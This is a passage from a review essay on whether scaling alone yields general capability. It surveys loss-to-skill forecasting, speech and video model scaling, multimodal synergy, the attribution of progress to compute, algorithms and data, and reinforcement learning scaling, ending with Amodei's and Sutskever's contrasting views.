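In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed one part of the training recipe at a time and compared more than 6,000 saved versions of models. Changing the training data shifted the relation between losses substantially. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, had a moderate effect. Replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different network design, made little difference, and model size and training settings had negligible effects.

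This partly supports the strong scaling hypothesis, since it suggests that researchers don't need a new architecture for each skill. But it also means that the kind of data matters as well as the amount. Two developers could reach the same loss on the same test text with models that are good at different things. The choice of text for measuring loss can also change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a collection that includes code. On one test of reading and conversation, the RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models with the same loss on web text, but lower than C4 models with the same loss on code.

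A model's loss on a test's correct answers can also fall predictably without the model getting better at the test. On ARC-Challenge, the Mamba models' loss on the correct answers fell along a power law, yet the models never did better than guessing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues cite a 2024 study that helps explain this. In it, Du and colleagues found that accuracy on some tasks stays at chance until the loss falls below a certain level. A researcher could not tell where that level is from the smooth decline in loss alone.

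### Forecasting a new skill

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained small models (14 million to 600 million parameters) either by repeating the same text or by adding paraphrases of it. On each benchmark, all the models' results fell on a single curve when plotted against their loss on held-out text. Loss can therefore summarise ability well across different ways of using the data, when the data come from similar sources.

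*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) describes models trained on written descriptions of molecules. Their pretraining loss fell steadily with size and data, as scaling laws predict, but on some tasks a lower loss didn't predict better results. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an earlier finding that language models with identical pretraining loss can differ substantially on downstream tasks, and describes a search for other measures to forecast from.

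Another response is to use the loss on each token instead of only the average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a separate network to forecast a model's test scores from its past scores and its token losses on a sample text. The paper argues that standard methods are too rigid because they assume the average loss is enough to predict every task. The new approach may improve forecasts for tests that researchers already run, but it still has to learn from past scores.

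Commercial models are harder to forecast because developers train them further after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore uses pretraining compute to estimate what score is attainable after this later training. The attainable score follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. But models with similar compute still differ widely in their scores, so the curve is more useful for setting a target than for predicting how a particular model will score.

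Researchers can forecast a model's average score across many tests, and often its score on a familiar test, if they keep the data and training method fixed and smaller models already do better than chance. The forecasts become much less reliable when the data or the method changes, and developers usually change both between model generations.

Skills that no model has yet are even harder to predict. In the ten-step example, a model that gets half the steps right and one that gets none right would both almost certainly score zero on 100 problems. The first might succeed after its loss halves a few more times, but the second might never succeed. Unless researchers can identify the steps and test them separately, they can't tell from a score of zero which kind of model they have. The strong scaling hypothesis is a claim about such skills, since general capability includes tasks that models cannot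 yet do.

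## Do similar curves bring similar abilities in different modalities?

Text models gained a wide range of skills as their loss fell. If the shape of the loss curve indicated growing general capability, models of video or sound should gain a similar range as their loss falls. *An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos* (Rajasegaran, 2025) reports that video models follow curves similar to those of language models, though at a different rate. What the models learned also helped with recognising images, tracking objects and robotic manipulation. But these are mostly perceptual skills, while language models can also translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems.

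### Levine's explanation

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, proposes a reason for the difference. He starts from scientists' preference for simple theories that predict a lot, such as Hooke's law for springs. By analogy, if a simple algorithm reproduces many functions of the human mind, the mind probably learns in a similar way. Language models seem to use such an algorithm, so one might hope that the same algorithm, applied to video, would learn about the physical world as people do from experience.

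Levine then offers a different explanation of why language models work. They may acquire their abilities by copying the products of human thought, which he calls "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". People learned how the world works and wrote down their conclusions. A model that predicts their writing can pick up some of those conclusions without the learning process that produced them. Video contains no such record, which Levine thinks is why video prediction has not yielded the same results.

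Long division shows how an ability can help prediction more in one modality than in another. In a written solution, each line of working follows from the line before, so a model that can divide will predict the text better than one that can't. A video of someone doing the same division in their head shows a person sitting still. Almost all the prediction error comes from the light, the background and small movements of the face, and being able to divide would hardly reduce it.

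Ilya Sutskever argues that predicting text well requires understanding the reality that produced it. The reality behind most video is gravity, surfaces and movement rather than people's ideas, so his argument also suggests that a text model and a video model could follow the same form of curve and learn different things.

The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* describes a rival to the theory that language models mainly copy minds. In the rival theory, predicting text leads a model to form its own model of the world, because language mirrors the structure of reality. If so, video might be a slower way to learn some of the same things. The lag in video fits both theories, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them.

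### Speech contains the same thoughts as text

Speech allows a better test of Levine's explanation. A recording of someone telling a story contains the same thoughts as its transcript. If human thought in the data were all that mattered, speech models should gain language skills about as fast as text models.

Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, measured how fast they do. They trained more than 50 speech models, with between 20 million and 823 million parameters, on recordings converted into 25 tokens per second. They compared these with existing text models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model took three tests in which it had to give the higher probability to one of two options, so guessing would score 50 per cent:

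- **Grammar:** a grammatical sentence against an ungrammatical one.
- **Topic:** the true ending of a short story against an ending from another story.
- **Common sense:** the true ending against one that fits the topic but makes less sense.

The speech models' loss followed the usual formula. As with text, the best use of extra compute was to increase model size and data equally. Test scores also rose as a power of compute until they began to level off, but the exponents were much smaller for speech than for text. The last column of the table, calculated from the two exponents, shows how much more compute a speech model needs to match the gain a text model gets from ten times the compute.

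| Test | Exponent for text | Exponent for speech | Increase needed for speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | about 1,400 times |
| Topic | 0.039 | 0.025 | about 36 times |
| Common sense | 0.046 | 0.017 | about 500 times |

Cuervo and Marxer summarise this by saying that speech models improve up to three orders of magnitude more slowly than text models. Their formula implies that the gap keeps widening, because it takes a much larger increase in compute for speech to match each further tenfold increase for text. On grammar, matching a hundredfold increase for text would take nearly 2 million times the compute for speech. They consider such extrapolations optimistic, since scores level off near their maximum.

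This is hard to predict from the loss curves. According to Cuervo and Marxer's fits, a speech model needs about 27 times the compute to match the fall in reducible loss that a text model gets from ten times the compute. That disadvantage is real but much smaller than the one on tests of grammar or common sense. The comparison is rough because test scores and losses are different quantities.

Cuervo and Marxer also tested more directly whether skill improves along with loss. A window of 2,050 sound tokens holds only about a dozen spoken sentences, so they merged common runs of sounds into longer tokens to fit more speech into it. The recordings and the type of network stayed the same. Loss fell with compute at least as well as before, but skills improved more slowly, and scores on the common-sense test did not seem to improve at all. They had expected the longer tokens to help and had no explanation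 for the result.

At every model size, models trained on synthetic readings of simple children's stories did better on both story tests than models trained on the same number of tokens from audiobooks. This is probably because a whole children's story fits in the model's context window, while the plot of an audiobook stretches over many pages.

Speech therefore shows that Levine's explanation is incomplete. How quickly skills develop depends on both whether the data contains human thought and what form that thought takes. Writing seems to be an unusually efficient form.

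Training on text can also help a speech model. In *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) took models already trained on text and trained them further on sequences that switched between speech and text. These models improved considerably faster with compute than speech-only models, and the best use of that compute shifted toward larger models and fewer tokens. At about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, their best model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4.2 billion tokens, while the optimum under Cuervo and Marxer's laws was 463 million parameters and 72 billion tokens.

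Maimon and colleagues left the compute used to train the original text models out of these budgets, which is sensible for a developer who can download such a model for free. The result shows that much of what a network learns from text carries over to sound, but with that compute left out, it doesn't show that speech alone can catch up.

Loss did not reliably predict ability here either. When Maimon and colleagues added synthetic stories to real recordings, the loss on real speech rose from 1.96 to 1.98, but accuracy on the topic test with several voices also rose, from 79 to 82 per cent.

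### Video models and the laws of motion

Physics is a fairer test of video models than grammar, because video shows it directly. When OpenAI introduced its video generator Sora, it described scaling such models as a promising route to general simulators of the physical world. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues tested whether scaling leads a video model to discover physical laws.

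Researchers used a simulator to make videos of coloured balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. The scenes were simple enough to calculate the correct outcome exactly. They trained models with 22 million to 310 million parameters on between 30,000 and 3 million videos of each type of motion. They gave each model the first three frames of a video, enough to determine a ball's speed, and the model generated the rest. They then measured the difference between the ball's speed in the generated frames and its true speed.

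Scale worked very well on new videos with familiar sizes and speeds. For a ball moving at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 with the largest. The measuring method itself had an error of 0.010, so there was almost no room for further improvement.

With sizes and speeds outside the training range, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 35 times its error within that range. Neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 with 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million training videos. Kang and colleagues also saw no improvement on this task with a model of 456 million parameters. Anyone who tested only familiar cases would have concluded that the model had learned the law of inertia, which says that a ball keeps its speed unless something acts on it.

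Further tests suggest that the models had instead learned to imitate training videos that looked similar. Kang and colleagues trained one model only on fast balls moving left or right. When they showed it a slow ball moving right, the model sometimes made the ball reverse direction. Another model had seen only red balls and blue squares. It turned a red square into a ball, and the same preference for colour over shape appeared in all 1,400 test cases.

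The models were much better at recombining familiar things. In a second set of experiments, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which makes 70 possible combinations. Kang and colleagues reserved ten for testing and asked people to judge whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

| Parameters | Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
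|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Both variety and model size helped. The number of videos rose from 600,000 to 6 million as the number of combinations increased, so the design doesn't fully separate variety from quantity. But the results on familiar combinations barely changed, which suggests that variety mattered more than quantity. This is good evidence for a limited version of the skill claim, that scaling can teach a video model to combine events it has seen into new scenes.

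Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is insufficient for video models to uncover fundamental physical laws. Their experiments support this for small models trained on narrow data, but the conclusion is less secure for the largest video models. Peike Li, in an online essay, points out that they used small models in a toy two-dimensional world, and bets that models which predict each state from the ones before will close the gap as they are scaled up. Gwern Branwen's argument also depends on data varied enough to make shortcuts fail, and 3 million videos of one ball in a limited range of speeds are not that varied. When Kang and colleagues left only a narrow band of speeds out of the training range, the model usually handled the missing speeds correctly. A model trained on a large share of the world's video would meet far fewer situations outside its training range.

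Even so, scale had a different effect in the 2020 mathematics experiments, where larger models did better on problems harder than any in their training data. Those models were also small and learned from artificial data. Two sets of models can therefore both improve steadily on familiar examples while only one improves on unfamiliar ones.

Video models have grown larger, but the survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current ones reproduce regularities such as falling objects and flowing liquids without enforcing physical laws as hard constraints. It leaves open whether a system can learn those laws from video alone or must also act and observe the results.

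### What Veo 3 can do without special training

The best evidence that video models are becoming more general comes from Google DeepMind. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the company's video generator, Veo 3, on tasks nobody had trained it to do. Researchers had long built a separate system for each visual task, such as finding the edges of objects. Language processing was divided in the same way until large language models began to do most tasks from a written instruction.

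Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, then checked whether the video it generated carried out the task. In a maze, for example, a red circle had to slide along the path to a green one without crossing a wall. They examined 18,384 videos across 62 tasks they judged by eye and 7 they measured.

Veo 3 found a valid route through 5×5 mazes within ten attempts 78 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for its predecessor, Veo 2. When asked to separate animals from the background and line them up, Veo 3 produced the right number of animals within ten attempts in up to 93 per cent of cases, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance. Veo 3 also removed backgrounds, showed paper burning and stones sinking, and completed symmetrical patterns.

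This is a broader set of skills than Kang and colleagues' results suggest, and it resembles the early progress of language models. Wiedemer and colleagues believe that video models will become general-purpose systems for vision, which is narrower than general capability. Their scoring was also generous. In the 62 tasks judged by eye, they counted a single success in twelve attempts as a sign of the ability. Allowing ten attempts at a maze also raises the success rate considerably, since a model with a 14 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would solve 78 per cent of mazes within ten.

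Specialised systems were still better at some tasks. On edge detection, Veo 3 scored 0.77 with its best attempt out of ten, against 0.90 for the best specialised system. Its results also depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. On the symmetry task with random patterns, its scores with the best and worst prompts differed by 64 percentage points.

Another difficulty is that Veo 3 includes a language model, which rewrites the user's instruction before the video is generated. Wiedemer and colleagues say this language model probably solved some of the tasks, such as Sudoku. To check the main reasoning tasks, they gave the pictures to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on its own. It could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the image, so the video generator must have contributed something to those tasks. But the generator had also learned to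 follow written instructions, so it is hard to say how much of its ability came from text.

The same doubt applies to physics. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) describes Veo 3's videos of a basketball bouncing downstairs, in which the ball obeys gravity and changes shape when it lands. But *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that when a generated apple falls, it is unclear whether the model understood the dynamics of the scene or followed a prompt that said the apple should fall.

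Veo 3 improved on Veo 2 within months, but comparing them does not show that scale caused the progress, because they are finished products rather than models that differ only in size, data or compute.

### Competition and synergy

The strong scaling hypothesis doesn't require a video model to become generally capable by itself, because one large network could learn from text, images, sound and video together. It therefore matters whether these kinds of data help or hinder each other.

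Aghajanyan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), gave this question an exact form. Two modalities compete if a model trained on both does worse than two separate models that see the same number of tokens of each. They show synergy if the joint model does better. For a joint model with N parameters and D tokens in total, the law is

joint loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A / N^α + B / D^β

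The constant C is the benefit of learning the two modalities together. The last two terms are the increase in loss from competition between them, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. Suppose C is 0.05 nats and the competition terms add up to 0.08 in a small model. The joint model's loss is then 0.03 nats higher than the average loss of the separate models. If scaling reduces the competition terms to 0.02, the joint model's loss becomes 0.03 nats lower than that average. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where the two losses are equal the competition barrier.

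They tested the law on speech and text with models of 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The largest joint model passed the barrier and did better than models trained on speech and text separately. This supports the idea that, with enough scale, modalities trained together can help each other instead of interfering, an effect that the caption models of 2020 were too small to show.

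The law assumes that the benefit, C, stays fixed while the competition terms shrink towards zero, so it guarantees a crossing at some size whenever C is above zero. Three model sizes for one pair of modalities are limited evidence that the benefit is constant.

Later work has found signs of the same pattern in images and text. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a study by Shukor and colleagues, who trained 457 models of various designs. Networks that processed the image and text together from the start did better at small sizes, but the design made little difference at larger ones. The paper also notes that several such studies added separate text to their captioned images, which changed both the amount of data and the share that was paired, so their results can't be used to determine how much the pairing itself matters.

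The main obstacle could be a lack of naturally paired data. In *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text*, the blogger alexiglad argues that modalities help each other most when they occur together naturally, as sound and pictures do in video. Text rarely lines up with either on a large scale. This fits the results from the 2020 models, where the amount learned from captions grew very slowly, though the captions also described many pictures poorly.

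Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), researchers at Meta and New York University, made a more detailed comparison in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They trained networks from scratch on text, video, captioned images and recordings of robots moving around. The networks learned to predict the next token of text and to produce pictures by removing noise. To test first whether training on pictures made a model worse at text, the researchers trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data.

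The model trained with added video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the text-only model did. Adding captioned images made the predictions worse. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the captions, whose language differs from that of web pages, rather than to the pictures. The same difference in language may also explain some of the interference between vision and text that Khandelwal and colleagues measured, since their vision data included captions.

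More training text consistently improved a model's pictures, but more visual data hardly changed its performance on text. Tong and colleagues think text helped partly because the tests asked for pictures that matched written descriptions. Levine would expect this asymmetry if text already contains the ideas people have drawn from what they see. But the experiment measured text performance by prediction error, so it could have missed gains in abilities such as spatial reasoning.

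Training on mixed data also produced some general skills. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned images answered such questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. In another test, a model predicted what a robot would see after a movement, and the researchers used its predictions to plan routes. With 200 billion training tokens in total, raising the share of robot navigation data above 1 per cent brought almost no further benefit. Ordinary video helped most. These results give the premise that one system can integrate its skills more support than it had in 2020, but only for fairly simple tasks.

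As compute increased, the best amount of training data still grew faster for vision than for language. Tong and colleagues found that it grew as compute to the power 0.53 for text, close to the Chinchilla result, and 0.63 for vision. Tenfold compute therefore calls for about 3.4 times as much text and 4.3 times as much visual data. They estimated that going from a billion parameters to a trillion would multiply the ratio of visual data to text needed by 51. A single network could not be trained on the ideal amount of both.

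Switching to a mixture-of-experts network reduced the conflict. In this design, each token uses only a small part of the network, chosen by a component that learns during training. The powers moved to 0.59 for text and 0.64 for vision, which halved the difference in how the best model size grew. This change is more than enlarging the same network, though few people would call it a fundamental new idea.

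### Data, objective or compute?

If video and speech models lag only because developers have used less compute to train them, the lag is little evidence against the strong scaling hypothesis. For speech, that explanation is weak, because speech models' skills improve more slowly with added compute than text models' skills do, so equal increases in compute leave them further behind. Better data and starting from a text-trained model changed that rate, which suggests that the lag comes from what the models learn from.

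The compute explanation is harder to dismiss for video. Veo 3 improved greatly on Veo 2, and Tong and colleagues' measurements suggest that vision needs unusually large amounts of data as models grow. *Position* (2024), which presents video as a "new language" for real-world decisions, argues that text and video are both plentiful online but that researchers have not used them equally.

More visual data does not improve results equally on all tests, however. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 billion examples. Results on many common, Western-centred tests of classification and retrieval had almost stopped improving. Tests of cultural diversity and of less widely used languages still showed gains, because the extra data covered rarer subjects.

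The training objective is a third possible cause. Next-token prediction suits text because text can be divided into tokens from a fixed list. In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, MIT computer scientist Vincent Sitzmann describes video as continuous and far more complex than language. A model that predicts every pixel uses much of its capacity on details that don't matter. One alternative is to predict only abstract features of a scene. In *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, Majumdar thinks predicting pixels minutes or hours ahead would be extremely hard and unnecessary, but defends it for short-term prediction because the task is simple and gives a clear training signal.

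Tong and colleagues' results suggest that the way a model represents pictures matters a lot. They compared encoders, the networks that convert a picture into numbers before the main model sees it. Some encoders had learned to compress pictures, and others to capture what the pictures show. On a test that asked for images requiring factual knowledge of science or culture, models with encoders that capture content scored three to four times as high as models with encoders that compress. The models had the same training budget, so scale did not produce this gain.

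The encoder they used most, SigLIP 2, had learned from images paired with text, so even in a network trained from scratch, the visual side was indirectly connected to language. Veo 3 relies on a language model to rewrite its instructions, and the speech models that improved fastest began as text models. Text therefore contributed to most of the strongest results in other modalities, which makes it hard to tell what a model can learn from those modalities alone. A cleaner test would be to train a model on video without text, captions or text-trained encoders, using as much compute as a leading language model, and then see whether it could solve unfamiliar problems that need several steps of reasoning.

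## Has scale alone produced the abilities of today's systems?

AI systems now solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for generations. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was made with AI in November 2026. Programming has changed as quickly. Dario Amodei told Patel in a February 2026 interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, that models were already writing 90 per cent of the lines of code at Anthropic, though he called this a very weak measure of productivity.

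GPT-3 could do nothing like this, and anyone who expected large networks to stall at its level was wrong. But developers changed several things at once. They trained larger models on more data, as the scaling laws recommend. They also improved the algorithms and data used in pretraining, added reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, and let models use far more computation on each answer. The 2020 curves for images, video, mathematics and text describe only the first change, the increase in model size and data.

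### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by working out how much extra compute should have improved models, then attributing the rest of the improvement to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to the way economists estimate technological progress. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that reaching a given performance took 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012. Compute budgets grew by a factor of roughly ten million over a similar period. Because the two gains multiply, they should be compared by their logarithms. By that measure, compute supplied about 60 per cent of the growth in effective compute and algorithms about 40 per cent.

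This division assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small language models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They compared LSTMs, modern Transformers, and Transformers without the main improvements made after 2017. The two kinds of Transformer had nearly the same scaling exponent, but LSTMs had a lower one.

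When two designs have different scaling exponents, the compute saved by using the better one grows with the budget. Suppose an old design has an exponent of 0.08, a new one has 0.10, and the two perform equally well at some small compute budget. At 1,000 times that budget, the old design needs 5.6 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss. At a million times the budget, it needs 32 times as much. The new design's measured advantage grows about sixfold between those two budgets, even though the design itself hasn't changed.

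Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 2023 compute budgets and added estimates for changes they had not tested. The table shows the resulting compute savings, with shares calculated from their logarithms.

| Change | Saving in compute at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Growing data and model size equally (Chinchilla) | 3.7 times | 16% |
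| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The reconstructed gains total about 3,360 times, a factor of 6.5 below the estimate of 22,000. The gains are much smaller at small scales. For a target that a Transformer can reach with about 10¹⁵ operations, all the tested changes together reduced computation by a factor of only 7.9 compared with an LSTM.

This supports the strong scaling hypothesis only for the period after the Transformer was invented. The largest gain came from the Transformer itself, and researchers who had simply enlarged LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times more compute for the same result. But the hypothesis presupposes a suitable architecture, and by 2020 researchers had one. The later changes to the network that Gundlach and colleagues tested contributed little, and much of the apparent algorithmic progress came from running the same design with more compute.

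The result also means that no single division of credit between compute and algorithms is correct, because the measured gain from algorithms depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers.

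The extrapolation is long, and the multipliers are sensitive to the exponent for LSTMs, but the two largest changes still accounted for most of the total when the researchers varied the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent. Ho and colleagues had looked for changes in the exponents and judged their effect negligible. However, they inferred this from published models, and newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also assumes a constant saving, but acknowledges that the gain at a fixed budget could be larger for bigger budgets.

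### How much came from better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025, which include the network design, the training algorithm and its settings, with public text collections from the same years. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

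Most of the data gains came from gathering more web pages and filtering them better. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The builders of the 2025 collection drew on the whole web and trained a classifier to pick out text that improves a model's results. The Pile, which came between the two, did worse than the 2019 collection. It included scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, which probably helped little on tests written in ordinary English. How good a collection appears therefore depends partly on how closely it resembles the test.

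Patel and Han warn that a large network may gain less from careful filtering, because it has the capacity to learn from a lot of mediocre text. They also think their method understates the value of work on recipes, since much of that work made very large training runs possible. Even so, their result agrees with other assessments. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had already made the same case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data and a few scale-dependent changes may explain most of the apparent progress in software.

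Filtering data adds no fundamental idea, which favours the strong hypothesis. But it is different from adding more of the same data, so it is not clearly a form of scaling, and the scaling laws do not measure its effect. The 2020 experiments kept the source of data fixed for each modality, so their curves could not have predicted how much a better dataset would help.

### How reinforcement learning scales

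In pretraining, the model learns from every token of text. In the usual form of RL for reasoning, the model writes a complete solution, perhaps thousands of tokens long, and receives a single score at the end. A typical method has the model attempt each problem 16 times, then makes the better-scoring attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

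RL of this kind therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If each independent attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, 16 attempts include at least one success 81 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in 1,000, that falls to less than 2 per cent. Millidge describes the arrival of effective RL as partly a data breakthrough, because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. RL contributes separately to today's abilities, but earlier scaling made it practical.

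Reinforcement learning (RL) also used little compute at first. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of RL for its R1-Zero model, or 3.75 per cent of the model's pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

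Khatri and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what such increases buy. They trained models on mathematics problems and tracked the pass rate, the average share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 similar problems held back from training. Their formula for the pass rate R after RL compute C is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose the model starts at 30 per cent, the ceiling is 60 per cent and B is 2.

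| RL compute, relative to C_mid | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1× | 30.3% |
| 1× | 45.0% |
| 3× | 57.0% |
| 10× | 59.7% |
| 100× | 60.0% |

Under a pretraining power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by the same proportion. Here, one tenfold increase adds almost 15 percentage points to the pass rate, and a later one adds less than one point. Part of this difference comes from the measure, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, while a loss can keep shrinking. More importantly, the pass rate can level off well below 100 per cent, at a point that depends on the method.

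In one comparison, doing the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches of problems and longer written reasoning also raised it, but slowed early progress. Other popular adjustments mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Methods that led when compute was limited sometimes fell behind as it increased. The choice of method therefore matters more here than in the 2020 pretraining experiments, where large changes to a Transformer's shape barely affected the loss.

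Khatri and colleagues could nevertheless accurately forecast how a good recipe would perform. For their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the results up to 100,000 closely followed it. Model size also helped. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher performance ceiling than an 8-billion-parameter model and surpassed its final performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

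A successor study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), makes the saturating form look less certain. It compared that form with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, on which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 training steps, both formulas often fitted almost equally well. The researchers then trained for another 150 steps, nearly doubling the compute. A model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts for mathematics tests held up, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable.

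A straight-line trend in scores cannot continue indefinitely because scores have a maximum. But it may be impossible to tell whether a ceiling is near over the range of compute that a developer can afford. Doubling compute is also a modest test compared with pretraining laws, which cover many powers of ten.

### Does reward create new abilities?

If RL only brings out what a model learned in pretraining, then scaled prediction is mostly responsible for the skills that appear afterwards. Cheng and colleagues looked for evidence of this by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. After RL on mathematics, their models usually solved more problems on the first attempt than before, but often fewer within 1,024 attempts. This would be expected if training had concentrated the models on their most common methods and suppressed rarer ones that occasionally worked.

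The opposite happened on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved. RL raised the model's success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in the two models' written solutions to 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.7 on average, down from 3.2), but about 13 per cent of its answers used one that the original model had not used in 16 attempts.

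They show mathematically that choosing differently among existing strategies could produce both gains and losses in coverage. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that a strategy was absent before training. For models of this size, the evidence leans towards RL making rare successes common, which is still a large practical change. A proof that a model would find once in a million attempts is close to useless until training makes the model find it more often. It is not yet known whether the much longer RL runs behind the leading systems go further.

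Using more compute to answer a question works partly in a similar way, by giving a model more chances to find and correct a line of reasoning. Forethought reproduces OpenAI's charts for o1, in which accuracy on a mathematics competition rises steadily with the logarithm of both training compute and answering compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer costs much more. Answering compute is plainly compute, but the 2020 scaling laws count only the compute used in training.

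### The dispute over what is being scaled

Amodei thinks all this confirms a view he wrote down in 2017 and called the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever techniques matter little compared with a few ingredients. He listed seven: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two concerned with keeping the calculations numerically stable. Predicting the next token and earning rewards are both objectives that can keep scaling. He said that pretraining was still bringing gains and that Anthropic saw performance rise with the logarithm of the amount of RL training across many kinds of tasks.

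He expects RL to produce general skills by analogy with early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalise well, whereas GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to. RL started with mathematics competitions and has spread to code and many other tasks, and he thinks it should generalise as it broadens. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues fit the claim that narrow training generalises poorly. Training on mathematics changed the performance of the Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions on many other tasks, and adding some code problems improved coding but did not help on every task. But their training was far too narrow to test whether broad RL generalises.

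Amodei was also less sure about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He said models already apply skills from checkable tasks to other tasks, but conceded that this might not be enough. The proofs of 2026 don't resolve this doubt, because mathematicians and computer programs can check a proof.

Ilya Sutskever reads the same history differently. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Pretraining gave companies a low-risk way to spend money, because more compute and data reliably brought improvement. He thinks a lack of ideas again limits progress, because data is finite and computers are already huge. He was reluctant to call the growth of RL "scaling", and said that once developers find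 a different way to train models, the line between scaling and simply using their resources blurs.

He also gave a reason to distrust impressive test results. Developers could use all the text they had for pretraining, but in RL they must choose which tasks the model practises, and they may take inspiration from the tests they want it to do well on. A model could then score very well and still, in his example, fix one programming bug by introducing another, then fix that one by restoring the first. Amodei responds to this kind of worry by saying that Anthropic chooses a broad range of tasks to encourage generalisation and is not trying to teach every skill separately.

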